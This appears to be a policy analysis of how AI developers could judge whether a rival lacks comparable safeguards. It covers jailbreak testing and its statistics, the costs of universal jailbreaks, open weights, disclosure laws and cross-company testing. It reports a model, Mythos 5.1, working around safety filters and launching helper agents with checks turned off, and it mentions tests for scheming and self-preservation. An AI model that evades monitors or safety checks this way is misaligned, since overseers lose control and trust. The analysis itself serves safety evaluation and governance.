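Residual risk also depends on how many people can use a system and how many of them want to misuse it, so a system with a weaker filter can pose less risk. Suppose a million people use a public model and 1 in 1,000 of them wants to misuse it. If 1 percent of those people get past the filter, 10 succeed. A rival offers an equally capable model to 5,000 vetted customers, of whom 1 in 10,000 wants to misuse it, and its filter fails to stop 20 percent of such people. The expected number who succeed is 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.20, or 0.1. The rival's filter lets through 20 times the share of attackers, but its system leaves a hundredth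 of the risk. This advantage depends on the vetting. If 50 attackers got onto the customer list, 10 would be expected to succeed, the same number as with the public model.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. But Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), went only to a small number of trusted partners. A competitor that compared only filters would conclude that Mythos 5 lacked safeguards comparable to Fable 5's, but one that compared residual risk might not, because access to Mythos 5 was restricted.

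Equally strong filters can also leave unequal risks if one model is more capable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company's safeguards make the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". "Comparable" here refers to the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, which implies that a more capable model needs stronger protection. However, more capable models are not reliably better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance.

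The residual-risk reading fits section 4.3 best, since the clause is about how a rival changes the danger to the world. But OpenAI can't calculate a rival's residual risk without knowing who its customers are and how many of them are malicious. It would probably have to measure the strength of the rival's filters, then use that and whatever the rival had published about access to argue how much risk remains.

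### What an outsider can see

OpenAI gives examples of how it might test its own safeguards. A rival could repeat only some of these tests.

| Safeguard | What the owner can measure | What a rival can learn from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Share of harmful requests answered; effort needed to defeat them | Much the same, if it has permission to attack the system |
| Monitoring of customers and account bans | Share of misuse caught; time until staff act; number of accounts a tester can open unnoticed | Whether and when its own test accounts are banned |
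| Identity checks and limited access | Who has access; signs of abuse as access widens | Sign-up requirements and published access rules |
| Protection of model weights | Results of audits and staged break-ins | The company's own description; thefts that become public |
| Monitoring and limits on internal use | Share of harmful actions that monitors catch in tests | The company's own description; incidents that become public |

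Outsiders have to infer how well a company's user checks and bans work from how it treats a few accounts. If the company never bans a test account, its monitors may have missed the misuse, or its staff may be watching the account before acting. Either way, the tester does not learn the monitors' recall, the share of all harmful use that they catch.

The account used can also affect the result of a filter test. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A tester with a flagged account would probably encounter stricter safeguards than a criminal with a new account would.

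A competitor cannot inspect the safeguards a developer uses internally. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does in internal use, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment test before staff may use a model. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. A competitor cannot verify that figure or find out what the monitoring missed.

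These hidden safeguards can matter more than the visible ones, because someone who steals the weights does not have to defeat the filters. A company that compared only what it could test might therefore rank two rivals in the wrong order. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 on the scale from the research organization RAND. Companies can use this scale to describe security in the same terms, but only someone with access to a rival's systems could determine its level.

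### Measures of strength

A capability test on the protected model is a poor measure of its safeguards. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because Fable 5's filters redirect those tasks to Opus 4.8. Such a score measures what an ordinary customer can get from the system but not what a determined attacker could get. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with safeguards in place, but in 2025 it called that approach "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately.

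A better measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the requests are designed to get past its safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the requests and tested only its own models, so the result does not show how either compares with a rival's. The measure also treats all answers alike, though AISI points out that an answer that breaks the rules may still be wrong, or of no use to a novice.

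AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. When it tested the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The existence of one in a rival's system is therefore not enough to show that the rival lacks comparable safeguards.

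*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to defeat and those from others about five hours. On one model that was otherwise well protected, the safeguards against some kinds of request took only about 10 minutes to defeat. OpenAI would therefore need a separate result for each area its clause covers. More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get past the safeguards against hacking requests on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

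The time experts need to jailbreak a system depends on who they are and what tools they have. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester using it might report a much shorter time than earlier testers did, even if the system had not changed.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every area and $24 for one in cybersecurity alone. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro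 could also be broken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

This is probably the most useful kind of evidence for section 4.3, because the models came from competing companies and faced the same attacks. It separates the two strongest models from the two weakest by a wide margin, but it can't rank the two strongest, since both withstood the attacks. The dollar figures are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that expert skill increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

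### How many tests a comparison needs

A system that passes every test may still fail in use. If it fails on a share *p* of harmful requests and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5 percent. For 300 tests the limit is about 0.01, so a system with no failures could still fail on about 1 percent of harmful requests. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates the limit, so ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures.

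A failure rate of 1 percent can be high if attackers can keep trying. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Two companies with equally good filters could therefore offer very different protection because one bans attackers sooner, and the speed of bans is hard to measure from outside. The calculation also assumes that attackers try requests like those in the test, but real attackers look for requests that the testers missed.

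Comparing two systems takes even more tests. Suppose OpenAI's model fails 2 of 100 tests and a rival's fails 6. The gap is 4 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much chance could move it, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 9 points. The rival's safeguards could be much weaker than OpenAI's or slightly stronger, so OpenAI could not "rigorously confirm" that they were weaker. If the true rates were 2 and 6 percent, OpenAI would need about 375 tests of each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

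A statistically insignificant difference in test failures would not show that the two systems were equally safe. If Anthropic had to match a rival's risk reduction, and its own model failed 6 tests while the rival's failed 2, it could not rely on the gap being insignificant, because its model's true failure rate might still be 9 percentage points higher. It would have to decide in advance how large a shortfall it would accept and then run enough tests to rule out anything larger.

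Large differences are easier to establish. With only 100 requests per model, the gap between Astra's 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent would have a confidence interval of about 21 to 44 points.

The times experts take to defeat safeguards are harder to interpret, because each may come from a single successful search. Suppose two systems are equally strong and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. The chance that one system takes at least *k* times as long to defeat as the other is 2 / (1 + *k*). A 40-fold difference would arise by luck about 5 percent of the time, and a tenfold difference, such as 30 minutes against five hours, about 18 percent of the time. Real searches are not this simple, and the experts know more about the two systems than the times show. Still, a company should want several independent attempts before it treats even a tenfold difference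 as real.

### One discovered weakness

News of a jailbreak in a rival's model is much weaker evidence than any of these tests, because it usually comes without a matching attempt on other models. Suppose two systems have equally strong safeguards, and each hour of searching either one has a 2 percent chance of turning up a weakness. A team that spends 100 hours on a rival's system and five on its own has an 87 percent chance of finding a weakness in the rival's and a 10 percent chance of finding one in its own. It would find a weakness only in the rival's system 78 percent of the time.

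In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a single report about Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards that got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the report showed a gap in Fable 5's filter without showing that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors.

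Companies also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an earlier claim, made shortly after the model's launch, that Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Someone who gets the model to answer a request it normally blocks may therefore have obtained only a harmless answer. An outsider who counted every such answer as a failure would penalize the company for blocking more than it needed to.

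Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily an attacker could find it and put it to use. A common scale would help companies compare findings, but this one has a drawback for competitor-conditional clauses. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what other tools already offer scores 0, so weak safeguards at one company can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at others. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw would have been severe then but would score 0 today. A company using the scale to compare two systems would have to score both against the same tools on the same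 date.

In the fairest comparison, the same testers would spend the same time on each system, with equal access and rules agreed in advance. A company's own staff are a poor choice of testers because they know how its filters work. They may find its weaknesses faster than outsiders would, or overlook weaknesses they have grown used to.

### Safeguards that keep changing

A company can replace a filter without changing the model or its name. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and restored it on July 1 with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. A test of the system from launch week would have been out of date by then. OpenAI has strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February 2026 and has a team on call at all hours for new jailbreaks.

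Safeguards can also become less strict. Both companies expect to loosen filters that block too much legitimate work. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". A rival that tested Astra at launch and matched its strictness might later be stricter than OpenAI, or might still be relying on an outdated result.

A finding about a rival should therefore record the date, the exact product and the type of account, and the developer should repeat the test just before acting on the finding. Section 4.3 also requires OpenAI to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If the rival improved its filters the week after OpenAI weakened its own, OpenAI might have to strengthen them again, and it would know this only if it kept testing the rival's product.

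### Whether open weights count as a lack of safeguards

Publishing a model's weights makes most safeguards against misuse optional, since users can cheaply remove its refusals and, as AISI points out, turn off any separate monitor. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded or ban anyone from using them.

There is a strong case for treating open release as a lack of comparable safeguards in itself. An unrestricted release rules out two of the protections in OpenAI's framework, monitoring and limits on who gets access. OpenAI also requires security controls for every model with High capability, and these are pointless for weights that anyone can download. If a developer openly released a model with High capability, OpenAI might not need to test the model's safeguards.

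OpenAI, however, does not treat publishing weights as a violation. It lists weight release as an access condition that a developer can vary and as a change that may call for a new safety review. It has also published the weights of its gpt-oss models, though it had judged these models to be below High.

Some protection can also remain in the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and OpenAI counts this as a possible safeguard. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects might not survive further training.

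This last argument is weaker than it looks. If filtering has permanently removed the dangerous knowledge, the model should stay below High even after hostile retraining of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, and Section 4.3 then does not apply, whatever the model's safeguards. If retraining brings the model up to High, the filtering has failed as a safeguard. So a model with High capability and freely downloadable weights has almost certainly lost the protections that OpenAI's policy relies on against misuse.

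The residual-risk reading gives a better argument against an automatic rule. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. This lag gives defenders what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between their learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it. If defenders have spent those months fixing the flaws that such models can find, an open release adds less risk than it would have at the start of that period. But the lag is down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and new defenses against a biological weapon could take much longer than a software fix.

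An open release can show that safeguards are missing, but not how far another company may lower its own. The release permanently raises the baseline because nobody can recall the copies, but only to the level of that model's capabilities.

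## What rivals disclose and what stays hidden

To learn how well a rival guards its model weights or what it does with unreleased models, a company must rely mostly on the rival's own documents. The most detailed are usually system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Developers also publish safety policies, incident notices and, in Anthropic's case, Risk Reports.

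### What the documents answer

Anthropic needs a complete list of competitors to apply its commitments to delay, but nobody publishes one. From January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, will require a state office to publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. That list will probably omit foreign companies and government laboratories that do no business in New York.

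Public documents reveal more about capability, though how much varies by developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, credits OpenAI with the broadest set of risk tests and Anthropic with solid tests of automated AI research. It found no data from xAI, the developer of Grok, on the ability to automate AI research. This is a serious gap for Anthropic's commitments to delay, which depend on that ability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got a failing grade for risk assessment, but outsiders can test the models whose weights it publishes.

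A company may announce that its model has crossed a threshold only as a precaution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If a rival did the same, its announcement alone would be a poor reason for OpenAI to reduce its own safeguards.

Documents are least informative about models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's governance framework covers models deployed outside the company and, "in some cases", models used inside it. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before rather than after a model spreads through the company. It credits Google DeepMind with adding internal use to its safety policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai with some protection against threats from internal use. Anthropic has published how often its monitors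 caught Mythos 5.1 evading controls. A competitor could read all of these disclosures and still not know that a rival had automated its research.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from tests of their own filters, but these results are not comparable, so outside tests such as FAR.AI's remain better evidence.

Weight security has no such substitute. OpenAI lists encryption, logging, approval by several people and a security program aligned with general standards such as ISO 27001. Any careful software company might have most of these, and the list doesn't show whether OpenAI could keep out a foreign intelligence service. The Future of Life Institute does not grade weight protection at any of the nine companies it covers, because they rarely publish anything about it. Weight security doesn't apply to the models DeepSeek releases openly, since anyone can download their weights.

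No company publishes an estimate of baseline risk. OpenAI regularly reports malicious uses it has disrupted, but these are only the cases it caught.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's index has the widest recent coverage of safety practices. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 or Astra. They graded against fixed standards, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the domains. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

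| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | B- | Yes |
| xAI | D- | F | D | D | No |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- | No |

The grades for xAI and Z.ai show why a developer should not treat poor disclosure as poor safety. Z.ai did worse than xAI on risk assessment, which covers a company's own testing and the outside testing it allows, but better on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks run by outsiders. The current harms grade also covers watermarking, privacy and military work, which have little to do with OpenAI's section 4.3.

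The institute relies mainly on public information, supplemented by a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it must take companies' official reports as true and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could mean that the company barely tests for dangerous capabilities or that it doesn't publish its tests. OpenAI could use the grade to decide which rival to investigate, but not to "rigorously confirm" anything about DeepSeek's safeguards.

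A second rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures only how open AI developers are. This third edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, according to the project's home page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company earns credit for revealing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. A company that fully described weak safeguards could therefore outscore one that kept strong safeguards secret.

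The transparency index is also out of date for judging current systems. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored models including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models. The index's staff compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a low score for one of these might partly reflect information the staff failed to find.

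Disclosure may also be getting worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the leading companies are disclosing less, and reports in its chapter on responsible AI that transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

California's SB 53 has required some disclosure since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These definitions don't depend on what a model can do, so a company that reached a dangerous capability with less computing power could fall outside the law.

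A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It does not have to publish the questions, the scores or its filters' failure rates. The summary is due only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, other than those who mainly evaluate or help develop it, so the developer can use a model internally for months before publishing one.

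Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A competitor can at least learn from such a description that a security measure exists, though not whether it works.

A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rival that formally weakened its commitments would therefore have to disclose the change, but a vague framework might let it weaken its practice without changing the text.

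SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban gives a rival's documents somewhat more weight as evidence, because a deliberate lie could bring a civil penalty. But it covers what a developer says about itself, so a company that spread false claims about a competitor's safeguards would not obviously violate it. If OpenAI used section 4.3, its claim to remain more protective than the rival would be partly about its own risk management, so the ban might cover it.

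The state has limited means of catching a false statement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law creates no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will have to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. The ban on false statements might even reduce disclosure, since a company's lawyers may prefer silence to a detailed statement they would later have to defend as reasonable.

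New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Act has its own prohibition on certain false or misleading statements. The New York State Senate's text of the Act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording could lead to fuller documents, but the Act allows the same kinds of redaction as California's law.

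The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires much more detail, most of which goes only to a regulator. Companies sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or shortly afterwards if the office agrees. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of the safeguards and their limits. It also compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its capabilities are fully drawn out.

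The Model Report states which attackers the company aims to keep out and how its security measures meet that aim. It also outlines how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The safety framework the company gives the AI Office must include an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. OpenAI could use much of this to apply section 4.3, and the estimates would help Anthropic judge whether a competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model. But a competitor will see at most a summary. The company must publish this only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercial secrets from it.

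| Information about a rival | Source of the duty | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of risk assessments for a released model | SB 53 | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | SB 53, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | SB 53, within 15 days of discovery | The same office; the public gets anonymized, combined information each year from 2027 |
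| Full Model Report, including tests and security | EU code | The EU AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Estimated date of reaching a higher risk tier | EU code | The EU AI Office |

California exempts both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from its public records law. Its definition of a critical incident includes theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a rival might not have to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. The EU code treats theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. In either case, a competitor relying on public notices might never learn of the theft.

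Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes how voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosure "behind closed doors". Regulators may therefore know more than a company does about whether the trigger in its policy has been met.

### The EU test for a "similarly safe" model

The EU code also lets a developer skip some duties, including independent external evaluation and a public summary of its report, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The developer must compare the two models separately for each risk.

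The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the AI Office must also have its Model Report. There must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, capabilities, behavior and safeguards. The code presumes this visibility for the developer's own models, but for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out a full risk assessment itself, including the weights.

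The new model must then meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It has no known features that would materially increase the risk.

A developer that is uncertain about the reference model must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so greater uncertainty reduces what it can use the comparison to justify. In the earlier example, refusals meant that a model's true score could be anywhere between 48 and 88 percent. A cautious developer using that model as a reference would assume 48. A new model that scored 60 would then fail the test, even though the reference might be more capable.

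OpenAI could not satisfy section 4.3 by passing the EU test, because the two comparisons serve opposite purposes. The EU test measures whether a model is as safe as one whose risks are acceptable, while section 4.3 applies when a rival's safeguards fall short. But OpenAI could borrow the test's visibility requirement and safety margin for its own confirmation. A rival's closed model would rarely meet the visibility requirement. An open-weight model would come closer, although its weights would not show how the rival had trained it or monitored its use.

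The code requires much less knowledge about another system when the comparison calls for more caution. A developer can classify a system as a "similar model" using whatever public or private information it has, and a serious incident involving such a model can be reason enough for the developer to update its own Model Report. The same approach would make sense for competitor-conditional clauses, so that limited information about a rival could justify extra checks but a developer would need something close to full access before lowering its safeguards.

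### Why silence is hard to interpret

Economists have a well-known argument that silence should be informative. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. Buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so sellers of good products reveal their quality.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay for the average quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with products above 50 would gain by revealing their quality. Buyers would then pay 25 for products from the remaining sellers, so those above 25 would reveal their quality too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to reveal its quality. By this reasoning, an AI company that published nothing about its safeguards would have very poor ones.

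The argument depends on disclosure being free. Suppose instead that it costs 20, so a seller of quality *t* receives *t* − 20 by disclosing. If everyone below *t* stays silent, buyers pay a silent seller *t*/2. The seller is indifferent when *t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40, and two-fifths of sellers stay silent. An AI company that discloses might give away a trade secret or a detail that helps someone steal its weights. A company with excellent security could therefore have as much reason to stay silent as one with poor security.

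Buyers must also know that the seller has something to reveal. An AI company may be silent because it never ran the test. Suppose a share *u* of companies have no result, outsiders can't tell which, and those companies are no better or worse on average than the others. With costless disclosure, companies that do have a result will publish it if their quality is above

*t* = 100 × √*u* / (1 + √*u*)

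If a quarter of companies have no test result, the cut-off below which the others hide theirs is about 33. Half of all companies then stay silent. Of the silent companies, half have no result and half are hiding a bad one. A law that requires companies to test their models and summarize the results reduces this ambiguity, but only for the companies it covers.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers can't lie and that everyone agrees on what counts as good. But outsiders can check few claims about an AI company's internal safeguards, and high scores for hacking or automated research may attract customers and investors while alarming regulators. A company that doesn't publish such scores could therefore be hiding either a weak model or a dangerous one.

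The usual pressure to disclose is even weaker when the reader is a competitor. In the usual argument, silence hurts a seller because suspicious buyers pay less. But if OpenAI assumed that a silent rival had no safeguards, the rival would lose nothing, and OpenAI would move closer to being allowed to relax its own. Silence also makes Anthropic's commitments to delay less likely to apply, because those commitments require evidence about rivals' progress and safeguards that Anthropic would then lack.

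### Reasons to exaggerate

A company's disclosures may be misleading. It can attract customers, investors and staff by making its models look more capable than they are, but it may also want to understate a capability that would bring stricter obligations.

Companies mostly have reasons to overstate their safety. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offered public reassurance that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Stanford HAI warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

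Anthropic's clauses could give rivals another motive to misstate their progress or safeguards. A rival that wanted Anthropic to slow down might play down its own progress so that Anthropic seemed clearly in the lead. If the rival had a highly capable model, it might instead overstate its safeguards to raise the standard that Anthropic has to match. These motives are probably weak compared with the need to win customers, but they give Anthropic another reason to check claims that suit the rival.

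A competitor's admissions about its own system deserve more weight than its reassurances. Anthropic had little reason to invent the finding that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters. Its claim that this was very rare needs more checking because it makes the model look better.

A gap in a company's published policy can also be useful evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure linking capability thresholds to deployment decisions. OpenAI could cite that gap when arguing that xAI lacks comparable safeguards. But it would still have to show what xAI had done with a particular model, since a company can take precautions that its policy does not require.

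## Evidence exchanged between companies and seen by private evaluators

A company that won't publish its filters' failure rates or the progress of its unreleased models might still show them privately to a competitor, or to an outside evaluator who agrees to keep them confidential. A competitor could check the evidence itself but would also learn commercial secrets. Using an evaluator keeps those secrets from competitors, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluator's judgment.

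### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

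OpenAI tested how well Claude followed its standing instructions when a user tried to override them, how well it resisted jailbreaks, how often it made up facts, and whether it schemed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic tested for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests.

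Neither company's models did clearly better. Claude was less resistant to OpenAI's jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini, though it matched o3 in one scenario after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Claude was slightly better than o3 at following its instructions when they conflicted with a user's wishes. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI's models differed so much that any ranking of the two companies would have depended on which OpenAI model was used in the comparison.

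The choice of prompts also affected the scores. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that OpenAI's human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. If two models each fail on 5 percent of all possible attacks, independently of each other, and testers keep only the attacks that worked on one model, that model will fail every test and the other will fail about 5 percent. The real bias was probably much smaller, because OpenAI ran the prompts on its own newer models too. A company may also have trained its newer models to resist its own tests, which would bias the comparison in its favor. OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

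OpenAI could not have used the exercise to apply section 4.3, because the two companies turned some filters off and then mostly studied how the models tended to behave. Measuring a rival's dangerous capabilities would require turning the filters off and asking about weapons or hacking, while measuring its safeguards would require leaving every filter on, as an attacker would find them.

Relaxed filters would still be very useful for testing capability. In the earlier example, if the developer relaxed its filters for a competitor and the refusal rate fell from 40 to 5 percent, the range of possible true scores would shrink from 40 points to 5.

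A company may hesitate to invite a rival's testers in because the Amazon report on Fable 5 led to export controls. Such access can also end suddenly. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in a dispute soon after the 2025 tests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

### What Frontier Model Forum members share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have a standing agreement to exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its executive director named the six companies at a hearing in June (Meserole, 2026). The companies that scored worst on disclosure, which develop Grok, DeepSeek and Z.ai's models, are not among them.

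The members signed the agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum worked out its scope with the members' lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The full agreement is not public. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell whether or how the Forum would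 enforce it.

Information in the third category could help establish whether a rival has crossed a capability threshold, if the rival chose to share it. The Forum's examples do not include overall failure rates for a member's safeguards, how well it secures its model weights or when it expects to release its next model. These are the facts a developer most needs when applying a competitor-conditional clause, and they are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

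Members share most readily when they face a common opponent. In April 2026, according to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling evidence that Chinese companies were training models on answers from the three companies' models. A relaxing clause discourages sharing. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak in confidence and OpenAI used it as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were weak, Anthropic would have good reason to stop reporting jailbreaks.

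Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks exchanging evidence privately between competitors is very hard socially and legally. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies have tried it and that they learn about each other mainly from public documents. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

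### Antitrust limits

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge exchanges of information case by case, an approach the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* in 1978. An exchange is generally riskier if it concerns future plans, identifies individual companies and is hidden from customers.

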